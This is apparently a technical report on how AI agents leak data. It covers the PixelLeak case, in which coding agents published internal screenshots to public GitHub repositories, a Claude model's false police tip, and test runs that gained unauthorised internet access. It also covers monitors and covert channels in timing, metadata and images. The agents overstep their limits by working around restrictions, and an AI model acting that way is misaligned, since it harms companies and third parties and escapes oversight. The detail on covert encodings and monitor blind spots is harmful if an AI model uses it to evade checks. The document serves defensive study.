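Shim and colleagues put side channels such as traffic analysis outside their threat model, so their results don't cover timing. FlowSeal may add a timing signal, because the assistant has to rewrite a blocked message and try again. In one test, the average number of model calls per run rose from 46.7 without a defence to 57.1 with FlowSeal. Someone waiting for a reply might tell from the delay that the assistant's first attempt contained protected data.

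FlowSeal partly protects against leaks through error messages. The checker answers in one word, which limits what a block reveals about the records, but a block still shows that the assistant's text was too close to one of them. FlowSeal also adds guidance to blocked calls, such as an instruction to request access from the owner.

### Detailed errors or uniform errors

Detailed error messages help an agent recover from a failed call and help engineers fix bugs. CaMeL especially needs them because the planning model can't look at the data to find out what went wrong. But a detailed message may contain the data that the system is protecting. Uniform errors reveal less but make failures harder to diagnose.

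Shim and colleagues measured how such guidance affects an agent. They removed it from both the assistant's instructions and the error messages, and disabled or changed other parts of FlowSeal in separate tests.

| Version of FlowSeal | Sensitive items leaked under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without guidance in instructions and errors | 8.8% | 74.4% |
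| Without the code that intercepts calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers "BLOCKED" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Checker always answers "SAFE" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Removing the guidance raised task success by two points, which could be chance, since each figure comes from about 315 runs. Leaks rose considerably, although we would expect them to fall if detailed errors were the main danger.

This is probably because the guidance describes a procedure without revealing what the records contain. Telling the agent to ask the owner for permission helps it behave properly without revealing anything about a diagnosis to an attacker. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the error messages, because the researchers changed the agent's instructions at the same time. The ordinary tasks also didn't include requests for sensitive data, so they provide little evidence of how well an agent recovers after a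 block.

It would help the software company to separate errors that depend on private data from those that don't. The agent can safely receive full details about a misspelt command or a missing permission, provided the wording is the same whatever the private files contain. If a failure depends on a private file, the agent can receive a general message while the details go to a log that only a few engineers can read. Outside services should see neither the general message nor the details, though they may still notice that the agent stopped sending requests.

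## PixelLeak: files and metadata that coding agents leave in public

A file that an agent publishes is easier for an outsider to find than a halt in a program's requests, because the file stays online until somebody removes it. The outsider can notice the halt only by watching when it happens. *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026 by the security software company Glow, reports over 13,000 internal images on public pages of GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. Coding agents had published the images while working for developers at more than 300 organisations, mostly without the developers' knowledge.

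Each case that Glow investigated began when a developer asked an agent to prove that a visual change worked, and nobody seems to have hijacked these agents.

### From a request for screenshots to a public repository

Suppose the software company asks its agent to fix the layout of a billing page and show reviewers the page before and after.

1. The agent fixes the page, takes two screenshots and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change for colleagues to review.
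2. It tries to add the screenshots. GitHub's image upload works only in a web browser, and the agent works from the command line.
3. It creates a new public repository, often in the developer's personal account, and puts the screenshots there.
4. It links to them from the private pull request, where the reviewers see a normal before-and-after comparison.

The company asked for the screenshots, so they are part of the main output. The public repository is a side effect.

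Glow reproduced this in its lab with Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, on a version of Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that GitHub fetches images anonymously when it displays a pull request, so images in a private repository would look broken. It was also trying to keep every file except the game's web page out of the private repository. It concluded that it had to host the images elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo". Glow considers this typical of the agents' reasoning at many of the affected organisations.

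If the agent was right about how GitHub fetches images, an image hosted this way appears in a private pull request only if anyone on the internet can read it. The working screenshots were therefore evidence of the leak, though the reviewers took them as a sign that all was well.

The agent hid nothing and described the leak plainly in its reasoning, where a monitor could have read it. But the monitor would still have needed a rule against creating public repositories, because the agent treated creating one as a technical fix.

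Some agents instead used gitshot, an existing open-source program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations were running it. Glow found more than 100 public accounts that had leaked internal work through it. One belonged to someone at a financial services firm, and its images showed a withdrawal screen for a named client.

The workaround also spread between agents. At one software vendor, agents began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill (a reusable set of instructions) and applied it to every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features weeks or months from release. Glow began warning organisations on September 9, about two months after that vendor's agents started.

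### How far to trust the counts

All these numbers come from Glow, which has a commercial interest in the problem. Markovic (2026) notes in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that Glow did not name the organisations, so outsiders can't check which images belonged to whom. This matters because 93% of the cases involved a repository under an employee's own username, and linking such a repository to an employer takes some inference, for example from the person's other projects or from what the screenshots show. Images from gitshot are easier to find because they are all under the same tag.

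The 13,000 images also can't be turned into a leak rate, because nobody outside the affected companies knows how often developers asked agents for screenshots and got them without a leak.

In a similar survey, covered in Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security firm Red Access reported 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items that people had built with AI tools. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data, and Axios confirmed several exposed apps itself. Some of those tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, while the PixelLeak agents made the images public on their own initiative. The survey makes leaks on Glow's scale more plausible but doesn't confirm Glow's figures.

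Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026) reports that GitHub's command-line tool has a new option for attaching images, which may have removed the original obstacle. The article is AI-generated and therefore a weak source. Skills that already describe the old workaround would still direct agents to use it.

### Why company monitoring missed the images

At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent published screenshots containing a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. The agent had run on an employee's laptop and used the employee's personal GitHub account, and the security team was not monitoring either one for such leaks. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, points out that checks limited to the company's own GitHub organisation do not cover such images.

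Someone who checks the right account may still miss a leaked image. An image attached to a release, which is GitHub's way of distributing a finished version of a program, doesn't appear in the repository's file list, so the repository can look empty. The scanners that catch a password in code search text, so they don't detect the same password in a picture.

A monitor could use a model that reads images to look for personal data in screenshots. screenpipe's *ScreenLeak* tested such models on 221 artificial screenshots of apps such as Slack and Outlook, and reports that they could not locate personal data in the images at all. But the test was stricter than a monitor's job. A model scored only if it drew a box around the data and the area shared with the correct box was at least 30% of the total area the two boxes covered. A monitor only has to notice that a screenshot contains a customer's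 name. It could also flag any internal screenshot that anyone can download, without reading the contents.

### What file metadata can disclose

Replacing the customer records with invented ones would make the screenshots safer, but files also carry metadata, which is information about a file or its history. GitHub is built on Git, a program that saves each set of changes as a commit with its author, date and a short description.

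| Metadata | What it can disclose | Whether ordinary review shows it |
|---|---|---|
| File name | A customer's name or an unreleased feature | In the file list, but not beside an image in a pull request |
| File size | Whether a file changed, and roughly how much it contains | On the file's own page |
| Dates | When a team worked on something, and the developer's time zone | GitHub shows the date, but the time zone is in the raw commit |
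| Author fields | A developer's name and email address, and so the employer | GitHub usually shows a username, and the address is in the raw commit |
| Commit records | Descriptions of the work, and old versions of deleted files | Only if the reviewer opens the history |
| Embedded image data | The program that made the image, the time, and for some photographs the place | Only in software that displays it |

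If the agent commits from a work laptop, Git may record the developer's work email address in the author field. That address links the repository to the company, even if the account looks anonymous and no image names the company. The company can find these leaks by searching public commits for its email domain.

Commit records make a leak hard to reverse. In Glow's lab test, the agent linked to the screenshots in a specific commit. Deleting them in a later commit removes them from the current files but not from the history, so the link normally keeps working. To remove them fully, the company would have to delete the whole repository. Glow also advises asking anyone with a copy to delete it and replacing anything legible in the images, such as a key.

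Metadata can also carry a deliberate message, much as a file's existence did in Secure Xenix. A date recorded to the second has 86,400 possible values within one day, or about 16.4 bits, so four dates can encode a 64-bit key. Setting every date to midnight before publication would remove this channel with almost no downside. File names and commit descriptions are harder to restrict because they are free text and reviewers need them.

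Some evidence suggests that repository histories contain more than their owners realise. Briefly's *AI companies keep publishing private API keys to GitHub* describes how the security company Wiz found AI companies' keys by scanning full commit histories. However, Wiz was looking for keys, not revealing names or dates. Glow counted images, and AgentLeak only demonstrated leaks through files that agents create, so neither shows how often agents disclose information through metadata.

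### A false tip that went unnoticed for months

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site, falsely suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had been told to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. The Philadelphia police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

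Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, Anthropic took at least 62 days to discover the tip and at most 19 more to notify the police.

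Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases in which Claude acted on real websites during tests or internal work, including sites run by US government agencies. The company called the real-world impact minimal. It had recorded the cases in transcripts of the runs, but found most of them only in a review that began in July. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed, so there is no way to calculate how common the incidents were.

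The review started with cybersecurity tests, because Anthropic was looking for something worse. Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the search grew:

- A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of runs that also had internet access.
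- Anthropic noticed those runs in August, while preparing transcripts for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January.
- The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, or 1.9%, and found no further incident as severe as the first four.

The January incident had therefore been on record for about seven months. The false tip would not have counted in the large scan even if its transcript was included, because Anthropic was looking for break-ins. Anthropic later widened the search to milder cases.

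Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. In its report, the company says the tools blocked every case described there. That is a reasonable first test, but it is weaker evidence of how the tools would handle a new kind of action, because developers can fit a tool to cases they already know.

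### Checking actions and checking the final state

In both incidents, a record existed, but nobody was responsible for checking what had changed in the outside world. The developers who used gitshot or a public repository looked at the screenshots, their reviewers looked at the code, and the security team looked at the company's own GitHub organisation. Anthropic had the transcript of the false tip, while the police had the tip but could not know that a model had written it.

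A company can check an agent's actions (its commands and requests) before or after they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does this. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the step before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The alternative is to check the final state, which would have caught different things from the first check. Before and after the task, the company lists the files, repositories, releases and sharing settings that the agent could change, then looks more closely at any difference that the task doesn't explain.

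| What the agent does | Checking actions | Checking the final state |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a public repository | Catches it if the monitor recognises the command and knows the rule | Catches it if the check covers the developer's personal account |
| Publishes screenshots with gitshot | Catches it if the monitor knows what gitshot does | Catches it if the check also covers releases |
| Submits a false tip | Can block it before submission | Misses it, because only the site's operators can read the tips |
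| Publishes a file and deletes it ten minutes later | Can catch it | Usually misses it |
| Sends a key inside a web address | Catches it if the monitor recognises the key | Misses it, because no file or setting changes |

For PixelLeak, the final-state check has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how the agent published the images, so a new tool or skill wouldn't defeat it. The company would need the developers' usernames but not their passwords, since anyone can list the public repositories in a personal account. Glow recommends starting with everyone who commits to the company's private repositories, including people who have left.

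How often the company checks also matters. If it checks every T hours, a file that is public for d hours (with d less than T) has a d/T chance of being online during a check. For a file that is public for ten minutes, a daily check has a 0.7% chance of finding it. Checking at the end of every task would catch whatever the agent left behind, but it would miss a file the agent had already removed, which somebody may have copied while it was public.

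A difference in the final state also doesn't show who caused it. A developer may publish a hobby project while the agent is working, and the check would flag it. The agent's trace can show that the agent was responsible if it contains the command that created the repository, so the company needs both kinds of record.

When an agent uses an outside service that the company can't inspect, such as a police tip line, the company can only check the agent's actions. Anthropic, quoted in Fortune, described most of the reported behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The PixelLeak agents did the same when they couldn't attach an image. A monitor could therefore prioritise runs in which a step failed and the agent then reached the same goal through a service it hadn't used before. Agents often recover from errors in harmless ways, so this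 would produce false alarms, but far fewer than reviewing every web request. It would not have caught the false tip, because the form worked. To prevent such a tip, the monitor would have to stop any submission to a real website that the task's author hadn't approved.

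## Designs that limit what can leave, and an inventory for one coding agent

A monitor that checks an agent's actions has to recognise the harmful ones. Some designs avoid this requirement by limiting how much outsiders can learn, whatever the agent does. The US Naval Research Laboratory's Pump has taken this approach since 1993 for data that may flow in only one direction. Two proposals from 2026 apply it to AI agents. One is a monitor that rewrites everything an agent sends, and the other is a plan for an operating system called AgenticOS.

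### The Pump and its delayed receipts

Suppose customers' bug reports have to reach the protected network where the coding agent works, and nothing may flow back. The sender still needs a receipt for each report to determine whether to resend it. Even an empty receipt can leak information, because the protected side can influence when it arrives. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) studies this problem for military computers.

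A buffer hides most of this. One trusted program stores each message in the buffer and sends the receipt, and another delivers the message to the protected side later. The receipt's timing reveals nothing about the protected side until the buffer is full. After that, each new message and its receipt have to wait until the protected side accepts an old message. A hijacked program on the protected side could let the buffer fill and then send information by choosing how long each sender waits. If the shortest possible wait is 10 milliseconds, this channel can carry up to 100 bits per second.

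The Pump therefore adds a random delay to receipts even when the buffer has room. It sets the average of that delay with this formula:

average added delay = H − O − p·s

H is the average time the protected side took to accept its most recent messages, and O is the fixed time that sending a receipt takes anyway. In the last term, which corrects for a full buffer, p is the probability that the buffer is full and s is the average extra wait when it is. If H is 50 milliseconds, O is 10 and the buffer never fills, the Pump adds 40 milliseconds on average.

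The sender then gets receipts about as fast as the protected side accepts messages, so the buffer rarely fills. Honest users lose almost nothing, because faster receipts would only have put their messages in the queue sooner. A hijacked program that stalls to fill the buffer raises H, which slows down its own later signals. Kang and Moskowitz estimate that this divides the worst-case capacity by the number of messages the buffer can hold. A buffer with room for 100 messages would reduce the limit from 100 bits per second to 1.

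Kang and Moskowitz did not fully prove that estimate. A hijacked program could also signal by changing the average itself, and they relied partly on judgement for this case because the exact calculation was too complicated.

The NRL Pump's designers chose a random delay with no upper limit, because if the longest possible delay were one second, a receipt that took longer would have to be a deliberate signal. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012) confirmed in *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* that the limit matters. They found that a sender can leak data indefinitely at some rate above zero if the delay has a maximum, but that without one, the scheme they analysed could deliver only a finite number of bits. A working Pump still needs a time-out so that nobody waits forever, so a slow leak remains in practice.

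Random noise usually hurts performance more than it does in the Pump. Moskowitz and Kang described a database in which an update succeeds only if all 15 users' copies accept it, so a user with secret data can signal by refusing. The database can obscure the signal by adding random refusals. In their model, raising each user's refusal rate from 10% to 20% cuts the leak from about 0.15 to 0.03 bits per update, but it also raises the number of attempts an honest user needs per update from about five to about 28.

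*Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) describes a later version of the Pump for networks and acknowledges another leak. The Pump has to notify the sender when a connection fails, so a program on the protected side could leak information by breaking connections on purpose. The design enforces a minimum time before reconnecting and records connections that fail often. With five connections and a ten-minute minimum, roughly five bits could leak every ten minutes. The Pump also ignores requests from unregistered senders, who could otherwise test which programs exist on the protected side.

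The Pump would suit a coding agent that receives bug reports from outside. It would not work for package downloads, because the agent has to request a particular package, and that request carries information out. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the Pump works only for programs that need little more than receipts in return.

### Rewriting what an agent sends

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor for the text, images and audio that agents send to permitted destinations. It is designed for cases where a hijacked agent hides data in ordinary-looking messages, which a filter that searches for known passwords would let through.

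The monitor first rewrites text into a standard form. Messages that look identical to a reader can differ in their invisible characters, and messages with the same data fields can list them in different orders. Eight fields have 40,320 possible orders, so their order can carry about 15 bits. Always putting the fields in the same order removes those bits without any loss to the reader, so this stage runs from the day a company installs the monitor.

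Later stages standardise visible features, such as spacing, punctuation and the choice between synonyms. By default, they only log the changes they would have made. The monitor also keeps a budget for each destination. Once that budget is used up, the monitor can delay or block text that looks like encoded data. In an optional stage, a language model rephrases the whole message, but Metere reports no measurements for it.

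The later stages could damage a coding agent's work. In Python, indentation is part of the program, so a monitor that changed it could break a patch. A code formatter, which many development teams already use, would be a better choice because it standardizes the layout without changing what the program does.

For images and audio, Metere relies on signed proof of origin, because no classifier can reliably tell a real recording from data converted into sound. When the system starts, the company fixes which signing keys to trust and which kinds of media the agent may send, such as charts or screenshots. A trusted program then signs each file it produces, and the signature covers a fingerprint of the exact contents. If the signature is valid, the fingerprint matches and the kind of file is allowed, the monitor lets the file through unchanged. Otherwise, it removes detail too fine for people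 to see or hear.

A signature proves which program made a file, but not that the file is safe to send. If the agents in PixelLeak had used a trusted screenshot program, the monitor would have let their images through with the customer data still in them. Metere also accepts that a hijacked program could sign anything until someone restarts it.

### Fifteen encoders and what remained

Metere tested the monitor with 15 encoders, which are programs that each hide data in a particular way. An encoder put random bits X into a message, the monitor processed the message, and a matching receiver tried to recover the bits as Y. Metere measured the residual capacity as the mutual information between the two:

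I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ]

The sum covers every combination of an original bit and a recovered bit. The result is 1 if the receiver is always right and 0 if the recovered bits are unrelated to the original ones. It is only about 0.03 for a receiver that is right 60% of the time.

Counting correct answers would be less accurate. A receiver that always answers "1" gets no information, but by luck it may be right 48% or 52% of the time, and a formula based on accuracy would count that as a small leak. Metere also applies a standard correction for small samples and sets negative results to zero, so a very weak leak could be measured as zero.

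With every stage enforced, 14 of the 15 encoders had a residual capacity of zero.

| What the encoder used | Default settings | Every stage enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, look-alike letters or field order | Closed | Closed |
| Spacing, punctuation, synonyms or blocks of encoded text | Open, but logged | Closed |
| Message timing | Not limited | Closed |
| Fine detail in unsigned images and audio, or the order of images | Closed | Closed |
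| Average brightness of unsigned images | 3 bits per image | 3 bits per image |

Removing all differences in brightness would turn a dark chart and a bright chart the same grey, so the monitor rounds each image's average brightness to one of eight levels. This leaves log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image. At that rate, 86 images could carry a 256-bit key, and the agents at one company in PixelLeak uploaded more than a thousand images.

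Small colour differences probably remain a larger image channel than brightness. The monitor removes only the smallest ones, and Metere acknowledges that data hidden in slightly larger ones would survive. Removing those too would start to make the images look worse. If each pixel could carry one hidden bit this way, a screenshot of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would hold a million bits.

### What a zero shows about unknown encoders

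Some of the 14 zeros are much stronger evidence than others. The zero for field order follows from the design, because the monitor always puts the fields in the same order and no receiver can recover the original. The zeros for audio show only that Metere's receivers failed, and a better receiver might succeed. Gray raised the same objection to the tests of fuzzy time.

The zero for timing depends on how the sender behaves. The monitor keeps messages at least a fixed interval apart, which hides the original gaps between a busy sender's messages. But an observer can still see when a sender skips an interval, so each interval can carry a bit. Sending dummy messages in the skipped intervals would prevent this, but that feature is off by default.

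An untested encoder could also use something the monitor doesn't standardise. Metere lists message size as a possible carrier, for example, but gives no separate result for it. Metere also wrote the encoders and tested them on the product of Metere's own company, Enclawed. Anyone can add encoders to the benchmark, and results from outsiders would be more convincing.

More testing can't fully solve this problem. To rule out leaks, one has to show that an observer would see the same thing whatever the secret is, in every situation an attacker could create. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACE* that a finite set of observations can't establish this for an agent with unrestricted behaviour. In their example, two mail tools have identical code, but one tool's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template and the other's tell it to copy a password into the message. A reviewer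 who reads only the code can't tell the tools apart.

PACE checks each tool call just before it runs, and one of its checks searches for protected data in known encodings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this check misses paraphrases, translations and data split into fragments. In a test, an attacker who adapted to PACE's defences failed on all 30 targets. With so few targets, the attacker's true success rate could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

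### AgenticOS and its four remaining channels

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that gives agents no general commands for opening files or network connections. Before a task starts, the agent submits a list of what it needs. The system then provides only those operations, such as running unit tests or applying a patch, and a gateway handles all outside connections.

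Zhao and colleagues accept that four channels would remain. They give no figures for these channels, but the last column of this table follows from their design.

| Channel | What the agent can vary | Proposed limit | What an observer could still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When it makes a request | The system sends requests in batches at fixed times | Which batches contain a request |
| Size | How long an output is | The gateway pads outputs to fixed-size blocks | The number of blocks |
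| Presence | Whether it makes a call at all | Rate limits and budgets | Up to one bit for each chance to make a call |
| Choice of content | Which acceptable wording or order it uses | Templates and fixed lists of values | log₂ k bits for a choice among k values |

These limits work best in combination. Sending requests at fixed times hides the exact second of a request but not whether one was sent, so the system also needs a cap on the number of requests. Padding hides the exact length of a report but not its wording, which a template can restrict. A report with four fields and eight permitted values for each can carry at most 12 bits.

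Nobody has tested AgenticOS, which Zhao and colleagues call a "conceptual architecture". They report no prototype or measurements. They expect its limits to make the channels hard to exploit in practice, but don't say how many bits per second could still leak. In McDonald and Bar Or's tests, padding and batching reduced leaks from chatbots but didn't eliminate them.

Metere's monitor is the only one of these designs with published measurements of residual capacity. Kang and Moskowitz calculated the Pump's limit on paper. The laboratory later built prototypes and studied the Pump in normal operation, but by 1997 it had not studied connection set-up, error handling or recovery.

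### An inventory for the agent that fixes a test

With limits like these, the software company can work out how much its coding agent could leak through side effects. The calculation below uses invented numbers for a task that lasts ten minutes:

- Only engineers with access to the repository can read the full logs.
- An outside monitoring service receives a status code once a minute. The code has eight possible values, and the service gets ten codes per task even if the agent finishes early.
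- The agent may download up to 12 packages from a fixed list, in a fixed order. A gateway sends at most one request every ten seconds.
- The company replaces the dates and author names on files before it publishes them.
- The agent may try the fix up to three times. When the ten minutes are over, the customer who reported the bug learns which attempt succeeded, if any.

Each status code can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so ten codes can carry 30 bits.

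The gateway has 60 slots in ten minutes when it can send a package request. If the agent could use any number of them, the pattern of requests could carry 60 bits. The budget of 12 requests lowers this limit to about 41 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the about 1.84 × 10¹² ways to place up to 12 requests in 60 slots.

| Side effect | Who can alter it | Who can view it | Upper limit for outsiders, per task | Response |
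|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | The agent, its tools and the packages it runs | Engineers with repository access | 0 bits | Limit who can read them, and audit access |
| Telemetry | The agent and the program that runs it | The monitoring service | 30 bits | Limit it to fixed codes |
| File metadata | The agent and any program that writes files | Anyone who downloads the published files | 0 bits | Remove it before publication |
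| Request timing | The agent and its package manager | The package registry and the network in between | 41 bits | Limit it with fixed intervals and a budget |
| Error messages | The agent, its tools and the data they process | The customer sees only the outcome | 2 bits | Accept |
| Total | | | 73 bits | |

The total of 73 bits assumes that one outsider can see everything or that several outsiders share what they see. It compares with some typical secrets as follows:

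| Secret | Size | Tasks needed at 73 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Short key | 64 bits | 1 |
| Long key | 256 bits | 4 |
| Source file of 20 kilobytes | 160,000 bits | 2,192 |

At 20 tasks a day, the source file would take about 110 days to leak. No single outsider in the table could receive the short key in one task, but the package registry could receive it after two tasks.

Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion also includes a time limit, which matters most for a key. If the company issues a new 256-bit key for each task and cancels it when the task ends, at most 73 bits can leak while the key works. An attacker would have to guess the other 183 bits, which is not feasible. If the same key lasts a day, 20 tasks can leak 1,460 bits, more than enough for the whole key.

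The zeros in the inventory are correct only if the company's rules work. One 80-character log line can hold about 526 bits, seven times the total for the whole task. If someone gives an outside service access to the logs, the other limits hardly matter. The inventory also leaves out the patch and the traffic to the model's provider, and the company would need to add rows for those if outsiders can see them.

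Auditing can't replace the limits on timing. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security (2026)* describes a detection system that records operating system activity and the messages between an agent and its tools. By design, it can't detect signals in the time between calls or data hidden in spacing.

### What full coverage costs

Replacing file dates, using fixed status codes and restricting who can read the logs cost almost nothing and add practically no time to a task. These measures from the inventory partly answer the objection that covering every side effect would make an agent too slow and expensive to be useful.

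Checking what the agent does on the machine also adds fairly little overhead. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) tested a system that checks a coding agent's network requests and system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open or delete a file). Fixed rules and stored decisions handle the common cases, and a language model judges the rest before they take effect. This can catch actions that the agent's trace doesn't show. In one test, a tool checked a patch as advertised but also tried to delete a system file.

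| Measure | Without AgentBouncer | With AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 99.4% | 10.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| Added time per task | | 47 seconds |
| Added model cost per task | | $0.0036 |

For 1,000 tasks, this adds about 13 hours of running time and $3.60. AgentBouncer also caused 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail. If a task uses 40 calls, about one task in ten would hit one of these failures.

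The study shows that it is practical for a company to check an agent's actions thoroughly, but not that it is practical to close every channel. Joos and Pradel did not test covert channels, and a request that AgentBouncer allows can still carry information in its timing. They also assumed that attackers can't listen in on traffic to the model's provider.

Limits on timing are more of a burden because they slow the agent down. If the agent waits for each package before requesting the next, restricting its 12 requests to ten-second intervals adds about a minute, or a tenth of the task's length. Closing the channel completely with dummy requests would take 60 requests per task instead of 12.

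A local copy of the approved packages avoids both problems. The agent downloads packages from the company's own server without waiting, and the outside registry receives only the company's scheduled update requests. Someone has to maintain the copy, but it would reduce the 41 bits in the inventory to zero and make the agent faster.

The objection is strongest against a complete redesign like AgenticOS, because existing software would need changes to run in it and each operation would have to pass several layers of checks. Enforcing every stage of Metere's monitor would also be impractical for code. A company can close or limit all the channels in the inventory without either.

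### Keeping a secret out of the agent's reach

The simplest way to protect an access key is not to give it to the agent. An agent that fixes a failing test can often work with a dummy key. If the test needs a real service, a gateway can hold the key and make the connection, as Zhao and colleagues propose. A hijacked agent could still misuse the connection during the task, but it couldn't send the key to someone else, so the company no longer needs to know whether 73 bits are enough to leak it.

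Source code is different because the agent has to read it. The company can give the agent only the part of the repository that the task needs, and rely on capacity limits to protect that part.

Neither approach protects a secret as small as one damaging fact, such as the existence of an unpatched security hole. An agent has to know about the hole to fix it, and Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

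For such a task, the company could cut off outside observers until the fix is public and the hole is no longer a secret. The agent would use local packages and send no outside telemetry, and the customer would hear nothing until the company releases the patch. Traffic to the model's provider would still be visible on the network unless the company runs the model on its own machines.
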